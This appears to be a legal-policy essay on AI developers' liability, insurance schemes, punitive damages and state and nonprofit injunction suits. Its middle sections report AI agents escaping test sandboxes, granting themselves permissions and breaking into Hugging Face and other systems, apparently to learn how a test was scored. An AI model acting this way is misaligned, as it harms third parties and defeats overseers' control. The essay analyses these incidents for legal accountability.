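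In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that liability changes behaviour enough even where it exists. Customers stop buying a product that hurts them, which gives its maker a reason beyond the law to make it safer. That reason is missing when the people killed in an attack were never customers. Trout adds that AI companies are racing for market share, that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and that a firm has less reason to fear damages larger than its assets. On this view, even if the families won on duty, causation and care, developers would still have spent too little on prevention.

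His remedy is compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, ideally from one specialised insurer that the major developers own together. He works for a company that insures AI, so his proposal calls for some caution, although he says the company did not fund the research. The insurer would have no better record of past attacks than a jury has, but it would have to set a premium before anyone died, and it could inspect the developers' safeguards and change the premium if the safeguards improved.

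## Could the duty reach harm from AI systems that act outside their developers' control?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The agents were not working for a customer, and no malicious user was involved. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* lists other incidents that Reuters had cited, including a breach of an Australian health data portal by OpenAI's agents and several cases involving Anthropic's Claude models.

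A duty of care probably covers accidents like these. In California it covers them more easily than it covers a shooting, because no criminal comes between the developer and the victim. The victim may still recover little or nothing, because courts don't compensate every kind of loss and the developer could not pay for a large enough accident.

### Who could sue, and for what loss

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim. After a break-in, a company usually has to pay investigators, rebuild systems and replace passwords. If the intruder altered files or disabled servers, a court may treat that as property damage, though judges have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

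Customers who only lost access to a hacked company's service would have a weaker claim, because their loss is purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas company's underground storage site near Los Angeles leaked for months, and local businesses lost trade as thousands of residents moved out. The California Supreme Court held that the company had no duty to protect those businesses from purely financial loss. If an escaped AI system shut down a large cloud provider, thousands of businesses would suffer that kind of loss, and most could recover nothing in negligence.

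If an agent exposed patients' medical records, the patients would have lost privacy and might have a better claim under privacy statutes. The strongest claim would come from someone physically hurt, such as a hospital patient injured when an agent disabled the equipment treating them.

### Testing a system is not selling it

If a carmaker hits a pedestrian while testing a prototype, the pedestrian would sue over the careless test rather than a defective product, because the carmaker has not sold the car. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the two Restatements behind this difference. One makes commercial sellers liable for defective goods that are "distributed commercially for use or consumption". The other requires reasonable care from anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, whether or not they sell anything.

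Product law is therefore a poor fit for a model that is in training or used only internally. A plaintiff could reply that the developer sells the same model to the public, but the copy that did the damage was running in the developer's own test, and no customer had received it. Product law becomes relevant again when a customer's agent causes harm, and a stranger hurt by it could rely on *Elmore*, the case about the Rambler.

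Negligence can cover the period before an AI system is released. This period matters because, as Kierans and colleagues note, companies may use their most advanced systems internally for a long time to speed up their own research. During that time, the systems may have wide permissions, and outside regulators can't see them.

### Careless containment

Under section 1714 of the Civil Code, OpenAI would start with a duty of ordinary care. *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* would probably not block that duty, because OpenAI ran the agents and so helped create the danger. OpenAI's lawyers might cite *Gilead*, but that case concerned a company's failure to finish a safer drug. Damage to someone else's property from a company's experiment is a more familiar basis for a negligence claim.

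Foreseeability also favours the victim. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, discloses that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A sandbox is a closed environment for running software safely. After that disclosure, Anthropic could hardly call an escape unforeseeable, and other developers would struggle to say that nobody in the industry expected one. But the filing dates from October, so a plaintiff suing over the July breach would need earlier evidence.

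The main dispute would be over whether the developer breached its duty. Experts would argue about whether the test needed an internet connection, who was watching the agents, and how quickly staff could stop them. Some cases would be easy, because a jury can understand a wrong setting much as it can understand an untested wheel. For example, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured.

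A victim that can't find out what went wrong could ask the jury to infer negligence from the escape itself, as Gladys Escola's jury could from the exploding bottle. A developer controls its sandbox even more completely than Coca-Cola's bottler controlled its bottles. The developer could answer that agents sometimes find flaws a careful engineer would miss, so an escape doesn't prove carelessness. It could also ask the jury to reduce the damages if the victim's own security was poor.

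### What AB 316 takes away, and what it leaves

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not escape liability in a California case by saying that its agents chose the target themselves.

That argument was probably weak already. A superseding cause is usually a person's act or a natural event, and a developer's own software is neither. The statute still has some value because it stops defendants from presenting the AI to a jury as a separate culprit.

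A ban on blaming the AI doesn't create a duty or prove a breach. The plaintiff must still show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused a loss the law compensates. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the same facts can support both a banned argument and a permitted one. For example, if AI agents escape through a software flaw that nobody knew about, the developer may not blame the agents for exploiting it, but it may argue that no reasonable engineer could have foreseen it, and if the jury agrees, the victim bears the loss.

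AB 316 also doesn't divide responsibility between a developer and its customer, so although neither can blame the agent, they can still blame each other. The Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, but also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw.

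In its filing, Anthropic warned that the liability limits in its contracts may not be enforceable or adequate for claims over autonomous agents. Even an enforceable limit would ordinarily bind only the customer who agreed to it. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI without having a contract with it, much as Donald MacPherson sued Buick.

### Can a company answer for its agents as it does for its staff?

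Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If this rule covered AI agents, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI's containment was poor. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites a proposal to apply the rule as models become more autonomous.

Vicarious liability passes one person's liability to another, and an AI system has none to pass on. Mukherjee and Chang explain that current law treats AI as property, which owes no duties and can't be sued. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI legal personhood. A judge could instead ask whether a human employee would have been liable for doing the same thing, but that would be a new rule.

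If courts took that step, the Hugging Face agents would probably count as acting in the course of their work. METR thought the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, which is more like an employee breaking the rules to meet a target than one pursuing a private grudge.

Mukherjee and Chang would leave AI without legal status and use its observable behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. They developed this method for cases with many participants, such as one in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material. The method would add less in the Hugging Face case, because one company built the agents and ran the test.

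They also mention that people injured by an animal sue its owner or keeper. Owners of wild animals, or of domestic animals they know to be dangerous, generally have to pay even if they were careful. After July 2026, a developer whose agents had already escaped once would resemble the owner of a dog that has bitten someone, but a court would still have to extend the rule about animals to software.

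### Is it like testing rockets?

The law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The idea goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The English courts held the owner liable, although he had not been careless himself, because anyone who keeps something likely to do damage if it escapes does so at his own risk.

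American courts have applied the rule to blasting and similar activities. The case closest to AI testing may be *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Co.* (1967), in which a California appeal court applied strict liability after a rocket motor test damaged neighbouring property. Lockheed was testing its own technology on its own land, and the neighbours were not its customers.

Under the Restatement (Second), judges deciding whether to apply strict liability consider how likely and how severe the harm is, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether the place suits it, and whether its value outweighs its dangers. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the company that shipped it, because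 care could have prevented the leak and so negligence law was enough.

Under that reasoning, if an AI developer says good containment works, the victim will ask why the developer's containment failed, but saying that no containment is reliable supports the claim for strict liability. Anthropic has made the second kind of statement. According to Bloomberg Law, the company concedes in its filing that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

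Developers have better arguments on whether the activity is in common use. Only a few companies train the most capable models, but hundreds of millions of people use the results. The Restatement (Third) treats an activity such as transmitting electricity as potentially in common use even though few companies do it. It also limits this strict liability to physical harm. A court might accept the theory for an agent that disabled a hospital but reject it for the Hugging Face breach, where the loss was mainly to computer systems. Judges seem more likely to start with negligence, which needs no new classification.

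### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks that ordinary damages are inadequate for the worst risks. A disaster could bankrupt the developer, or kill everyone and leave no courts to award damages. A developer that expects to pay only for harms that courts can compensate would therefore have too little reason to prevent one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He also proposes that they award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases where a much larger harm could have happened, without requiring the plaintiff to prove malice.

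His calculation spreads the expected cost of the uncompensable disaster over the smaller cases that do reach court. In an illustrative case, a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100 million people. At $13 million a life, the value used in the earlier example of a mass-casualty attack, those deaths would be a loss of $1,300 trillion, so the expected loss is $13 billion. The developer also expects to pay $100 million in ordinary damages for smaller accidents. To make it bear the whole risk, courts would add $130 in punitive damages for every dollar of ordinary damages. A victim of a breach that caused $2 million of damage would receive an extra $260 million.

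Weil refines this by asking which smaller harms the same precautions would prevent as the large one. Better containment might prevent both a breach and a catastrophe, while more accurate medical advice would prevent neither. If containment failures account for half of the $100 million and courts assign the whole $13 billion to them, the ratio doubles to 260 to 1.

| Rule | Punitive damages on a $2 million breach | Share of the $13 billion expected loss recovered |
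|---|---|---|
| Spread over all smaller harms | $260 million | All |
| Loaded onto containment failures | $520 million | All |
| Nine to one, on all smaller harms | $18 million | About 7 percent |

Most suicide suits would carry little or no extra charge under the refined version, because preventing a chatbot from encouraging despair does little to keep an agent inside its sandbox. Weil's proposal therefore relies much more on incidents like the one at Hugging Face than on the cases now in court.

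The table's last row comes from *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a US Supreme Court case about an insurer that had refused to settle claims against a driver and exposed him to a judgment far above his policy limit. A Utah jury awarded the driver and his wife $2.6 million in compensation, which the trial judge cut to $1 million. Utah's highest court upheld punitive damages of $145 million, but the US Supreme Court found that award unconstitutional. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and that Utah could not use the case to punish State Farm for unrelated conduct across the country.

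In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court explained that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all of the harm in Weil's calculation is to people other than the plaintiff. On the figures above, a randomly chosen person's own share of the risk is worth about $1.60. Weil's defenders could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss. The main opinion considered the far greater harm that TXO's scheme could have done. But the Court explained in *Philip Morris* that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff.

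State law is another obstacle. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company is liable for them only if its senior people were involved. A wrong setting in a test would rarely meet that standard, but a decision by executives to continue testing after repeated escapes might. Weil acknowledges that his approach departs from existing law. A legislature could remove the malice requirement, but not the constitutional limit.

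The size of the award would also be hard to set, because experts can easily disagree about the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of 100, and the award would change by the same factor. A developer facing such awards would also have a strong reason to settle quietly and publish less about near misses. Weil does identify a real gap, since a duty enforced only after a catastrophe may never be enforced. A fee or fine set by statute would fill that gap without stretching the law of damages as far, because it would not have to be awarded as part of one victim's recovery.

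### Developers who cannot pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if it lacks the money to pay what it owes. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September. Together these would just cover the $130 billion owed in the earlier example of 10,000 deaths. But the company has also signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value above $1 trillion, so it could raise money by selling shares, but they might be worth little after a disaster it had caused.

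Insurance won't fill the gap at present. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic incident. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in IPO filings, so the warning alone is weak evidence, but insurers' behavior is consistent with it. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

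According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering insuring itself with investors' money. Self-insurance could pay some claims, but it doesn't give an outsider a reason to inspect the company's safeguards or charge it more if they are weak.

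Trout's 2024 paper proposes a liability scheme modelled on the one for nuclear power. The developer of a frontier model would be liable, without proof of fault, for accidents that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to work out which company was responsible. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

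Trout responds to the concern that a liability limit would encourage carelessness by noting that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect. He argues that victims would be better off with a limit well above what the company could pay, backed by compulsory insurance. Without a limit, he says, premiums would be prohibitive. He doubts that a limit much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects they would scale back their activity instead. For risks that nobody can insure, he suggests government backing.

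He also expects insurers to study how accidents happen and to inspect developers regularly, as nuclear insurers do using specialised engineers. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so they would not compete by ignoring risks. Compulsory cover would correct what he calls a winner's curse, in which the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger.

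Trout's case studies of nuclear insurance make this plausible, but nuclear plants are a favourable comparison because an inspector can return to a reactor whose design has barely changed in years, while an AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period. In the later paper, Trout expects the best results only if lawmakers write the insurance requirement carefully. He would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover. OpenAI was considering a similar arrangement.

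The nuclear scheme also shows a difficulty with special rules for catastrophes, which is that someone must decide which events qualify. Under American law, nuclear companies give up many of their usual defences only if regulators declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the accident did not qualify. Trout's proposal would reach further because it includes events that could easily have been catastrophic, but someone would still have to decide whether an escape like the one in July 2026 was such an event.

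## Can a court act before a catastrophe happens?

A court can't award damages until somebody has suffered a loss. To stop dangerous conduct in advance, a plaintiff needs an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A defendant who disobeys can be punished for contempt of court.

In suits filed between June and November 2026, ten states and a coalition of four nonprofits asked courts to limit how AI companies develop or test their models. By early December, the press had reported no ruling on those requests.

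### What a judge has to find

The plaintiff first needs standing, a sufficient stake in the dispute. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked Adolph Lyons until he blacked out during a traffic stop. The US Supreme Court held that he could not get an injunction against chokeholds because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again, though he could still sue for damages. Bereaved parents suing over a chatbot could face a similar objection, since an injunction would come too late for their child. However, *Lyons* binds only federal courts. A state attorney general also does not need to show a personal injury, because they sue on behalf of the public.

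The plaintiff must also show that the threatened harm is likely and irreparable, meaning that money could not make up for it. Mass deaths are plainly irreparable, but proving them likely is much harder. In a 2008 case about navy sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm does not justify an injunction before trial. That year, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued in Hawaii because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed their fear as speculative.

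*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) is more encouraging for plaintiffs. A company was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with permits from the state environmental agency. Experts testified that the ground could sink and that the chemicals could mix and explode. Although no such disaster had happened, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, because the harm was highly probable. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the required probability should fall as the potential harm becomes more severe. A plaintiff trying to prevent an unprecedented AI disaster would need a court to adopt Ryan's view.

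Judge Richard Posner put a similar idea into a formula for injunctions before trial in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). If P is the plaintiff's chance of winning, a judge should grant the injunction when P times the harm from wrongly refusing it exceeds (1 − P) times the harm from wrongly granting it.

Suppose Florida has a 20 percent chance of winning at trial and a needless six-month halt would cost OpenAI $10 billion. The order is worth granting if it would avoid an expected loss of more than $40 billion. If the danger is an attack that kills 10,000 people, a loss valued earlier at $130 billion, the halt would have to reduce its probability by about 31 percentage points. For a disaster that kills 100 million people, a reduction of about 1 in 32,500 would be enough. This calculation could justify almost any order, even on weak evidence, if the feared disaster were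 large enough. Requiring that the harm be likely prevents that, but also rules out orders against rare disasters that would be worth preventing.

Finally, the order must be specific enough for the defendant to follow and the judge to enforce. In April 2026, San Francisco judge Harold Kahn issued a narrow order in the suit by the woman who says a former partner stalked her. OpenAI had already suspended the man's account, and Kahn ordered it to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Anyone can check whether an account is locked. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that she also wanted OpenAI to stop providing therapy through ChatGPT. To enforce that, a judge would have to decide which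 of millions of conversations count as therapy.

### Florida asks for a halt

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims. Four are for violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's main consumer-protection law, and one is for public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The others are for fraud, negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

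Florida relies partly on the duty at issue in the death suits, and it asks the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers. But on the negligence claim, Florida seeks only damages. Its request for a permanent injunction rests mainly on the consumer law and the nuisance statutes. The nuisance claim links the duty to the injunction, because Florida argues that OpenAI acted unreasonably in part by breaching the duty it took on when it offered ChatGPT to the public. A judge who accepted that argument could cite the breach as a reason to restrain the company, without waiting for each victim to sue.

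Florida also mentions human extinction in its design-defect claim, arguing that OpenAI's leaders know of the danger and that it outweighs ChatGPT's benefits. This is a weak use of the risk-benefit test because the executives' fears are mostly about more capable future systems, not the chatbot Floridians use now.

OpenAI responded in June that it trains its models to refuse help that could "meaningfully enable violence" and works with mental health professionals, according to eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court after finding no federal jurisdiction over the state's claims.

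On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until trial. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Uthmeier's evidence included the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the RubyGems coding service and attempts to hack US government websites.

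To get a temporary injunction against OpenAI, Florida must show that it will probably win, that the harm would be irreparable, that damages would not be an adequate remedy, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. OpenAI has already defeated one such request. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block its conversion to a for-profit company before trial because Elon Musk had not met the "high burden" (The Washington Times, 2025). Florida has one small advantage over Musk. A business seeking a temporary injunction in Florida must usually post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves wrong, but a court can excuse the state from this requirement (Jimerson Firm, *What is a temporary injunction and when can a business get one*, 2026).

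Florida argues that AI executives have endorsed what it is requesting. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," its lawyers wrote. But executives who support an industry-wide slowdown have not necessarily agreed that one company should stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

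Pusateri also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, but it doesn't defeat the request, because a company that stops voluntarily can start again, and OpenAI has said it intends to.

The motion's request to halt new models has other weaknesses. In its June complaint, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from deceiving consumers and endangering them with ChatGPT, but did not specifically ask for a halt to new models, so OpenAI can object that the order goes beyond the claims in the case. OpenAI can also cite *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), in which Miami-Dade County asked a judge to make gun companies redesign their products. A Florida appeals court refused, treating the request as an attempt to regulate guns through the courts. Trial judges elsewhere in Florida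 must generally follow that decision unless their own appeals court disagrees. The requests about minors and misleading safety claims are closer to ordinary consumer-protection orders and more likely to succeed.

Florida's motion was still pending on 13 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), and the press had reported no ruling by early December.

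### Eight states and self-improving models

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, two months after states reached a large settlement with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same lawyers worked on, but each state sued in its own courts.

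The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers by calling a harmful product safe. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They also raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

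Besides financial penalties, the states want OpenAI banned from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for alignment, so if the two sides' experts disagreed about a model, a judge would have no accepted way to decide whether OpenAI had obeyed. A ban that lasted until an outside laboratory completed a named set of tests would be easier to enforce, though it would guarantee only that the tests took place.

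The states also have to connect that ban to the deception they allege. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, the obvious remedy is to make it stop misleading them. A ban on self-improving models is harder to justify as a remedy for deception, since nobody bought those models because of a false claim. Iowa's separate claim may provide a better basis because it concerns the testing itself.

OpenAI's public reply dealt mainly with children. The company said it had built protections for them into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The press had reported no ruling in any of the eight suits by early December.

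### Two suits under California's Unfair Competition Law

On 12 November the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four groups want a court order barring all five companies from further developing the most advanced models. They are suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. They also claim the companies' practices create a public nuisance.

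Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants' leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs cite Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's suggestion of a 25 percent chance of disastrous outcomes. The remarks are better evidence that the danger was foreseeable than that harm is likely soon, because neither man said which model would cause it or when.

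Standing may be the nonprofits' first difficulty. In 2004 California voters restricted private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to plaintiffs who have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group said it had diverted 200 to 250 hours of staff time to respond to an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court accepted that this could count as such a loss if the group had not spent the time merely to prepare a lawsuit. The nonprofits would probably need similar evidence against each of the five defendants. To sue over a public nuisance, a private plaintiff must also show a special injury of its own, which will be difficult because the feared harm would affect everyone.

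Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. They will probably challenge standing and argue that a judge should not set AI policy.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have the standing problem. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) describes the case as a direct challenge to a fast-growing industry. Bonta alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, but his case is much narrower than the nonprofits'. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.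 It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

That number would help Bonta prove that future incidents are likely, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An incident inside a laboratory is also poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but much better evidence that another company's systems are at risk, which may be enough to justify an order about containment.

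Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If he asks for an order before trial, he can use a California rule that favours public officials. When a government will probably win under a statute that authorises injunctions, judges presume that refusing the order would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant. Pusateri answered that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The allegations were still unproven.

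| Suit | Order on AI development | What a judge would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | No new OpenAI models without independent safeguards | Who counts as independent, and what they must approve |
| Eight states | No self-improving OpenAI models unless aligned with human values | Whether a model is aligned, for which there is no agreed test |
| Nonprofits | No further development of the most advanced models by five companies | Which models count as the most advanced, and what each company is training |
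| California | Changes to OpenAI's practices, including its testing | Depends on the terms, but isolation and monitoring are things an inspector can examine |

### How these suits connect to the duty of care

A plaintiff can win under consumer-protection or nuisance law without showing that the defendant owed anyone a duty of care. A victory for Bonta would therefore not mean that OpenAI owed a duty to Hugging Face, let alone to the victims of a future attack.

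The two kinds of case still overlap, and private plaintiffs often bring them together. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, combines an Unfair Competition Law claim with claims for negligence and defective design. Warnings from staff, test results and logs of earlier escapes are relevant both to whether a practice was unfair and to whether the company was careless. If a court made a final finding against OpenAI on one of those facts, a later victim might be able to stop the company from disputing it again. A preliminary ruling on an injunction would not ordinarily have that effect.

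An injunction could also influence the standard of care. If a court ordered OpenAI to monitor its agents continuously during tests, other developers would find it harder to tell a jury that such monitoring was impractical. But the order would not bind them, and OpenAI might agree to it in a settlement without admitting fault.

### Lead paint and opioids

States sue for public nuisance because it lets them seek a remedy for a whole community without proving each resident's injury. These suits have had mixed results against manufacturers.

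The main success is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). Santa Clara County sued paint companies in 2000, and other cities and counties joined. After a trial, a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to deal with lead paint in homes. The California Court of Appeal upheld their liability because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing it could poison children. It rejected the argument that private homes involve no public right, but it limited the remedy to houses built before 1951. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

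An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million to address the opioid epidemic, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision in 2021. It held that selling a lawful product did not violate a public right and that the company had no control over the drugs after it sold them. It also thought that judges should leave such policy problems to the other branches of government. The ruling doesn't bind courts in any of the states now suing OpenAI, but judges there may find it persuasive. California courts have not always accepted nuisance claims either. In 2021 a trial judge there rejected an opioid nuisance case, and in November 2026 an appeals court refused to revive the school districts' nuisance claims over social media.

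Bonta's suit answers the Oklahoma court's reasoning better than the other AI suits do. OpenAI was running its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so it can hardly argue that the harm came from a product it no longer controlled. The suits over ChatGPT are more like *ConAgra*, because they accuse a company of promoting something dangerous as safe. To rely on *ConAgra*, the states would have to show that OpenAI knowingly promoted a hazardous use, and selling an imperfect chatbot may not be enough.

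Bonta has more difficulty showing that the public shares the injury, because even a serious attack on one company is a private wrong. He argues that unsafe testing threatens any computer connected to the internet. That would affect enough people, but much of his case would then rest on harm that might happen, whereas in the lead paint case the lead was already in the houses.

The paint case also took 17 years to reach the decisive appeal. At that pace, a nuisance judgment would come long after the models it was meant to restrain were obsolete. So preventing a catastrophe would depend on winning a temporary injunction before trial, when the judge has the least evidence.

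### Should judges pause an industry?

The first argument against a judicial pause is that judges have limited information. They hear from two sides, have no technical staff of their own, and can't easily test a claim about a model that only its developer has seen. To halt the whole industry, they would also have to weigh delayed medical research, lost investment and competition with China, though patients and rival governments are not parties to the case. The suits in ten states could produce conflicting orders for the same model, and if only one state won, OpenAI might have to redesign its research worldwide to comply with one county judge's order.

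California courts can decline to apply the state's Unfair Competition Law when that would mean deciding complex questions of economic policy. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court declined for this reason to decide how health plans should divide financial risk with the companies that pay hospitals. The AI companies can argue that how fast to develop AI is a much larger question of the same kind.

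OpenAI has also argued that releasing AI widely makes the world safer. The Los Angeles Times quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comparing AI safeguards to road improvements and seat belt laws, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving. The analogy supports releasing products to the public, but it barely defends testing an agent that escapes. It also weakens the argument against outside control, since governments wrote the seat belt laws.

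The nonprofits answer that leaving the decision to the companies is a worse choice. They wrote that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, and that none has a right to regulate itself. Uthmeier likewise argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The plaintiffs can add that legislators authorised injunctions in both the Unfair Competition Law and the Florida act, and that a judge who enforces these laws is carrying out policy that lawmakers have already made.

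That reply works well against the claim that judges have no role. Courts have also supervised complicated institutions when they had to. In 2006 a federal court put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons. But that court had already found failures in institutions run by the state. The case doesn't show that a judge could decide, before trial, when five competing companies may safely build something new.

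The plaintiffs have a stronger case when they ask for less than a pause. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate test systems from the internet, keep logs that its agents cannot alter, report escapes promptly and admit an outside inspector. These measures would not prevent every disaster, and inspectors might miss a new kind of failure. But they address harm that has already occurred, so the plaintiffs would not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. OpenAI says it has voluntarily adopted some safeguards of this kind, so it would have difficulty claiming that they are impossible. It could reasonably reply that an order is then unnecessary, and the judge would have to decide whether to trust the company to keep the safeguards when competition makes them expensive.

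## Do chatbot statutes extend the common-law duty or freeze it?

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots and on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. None of these laws removes a family's right to sue for negligence, and bills that would have shielded developers from such suits had not passed by early December 2026. But a statute can change a judge-made duty even if it never mentions negligence.

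### Four effects on a court-made duty

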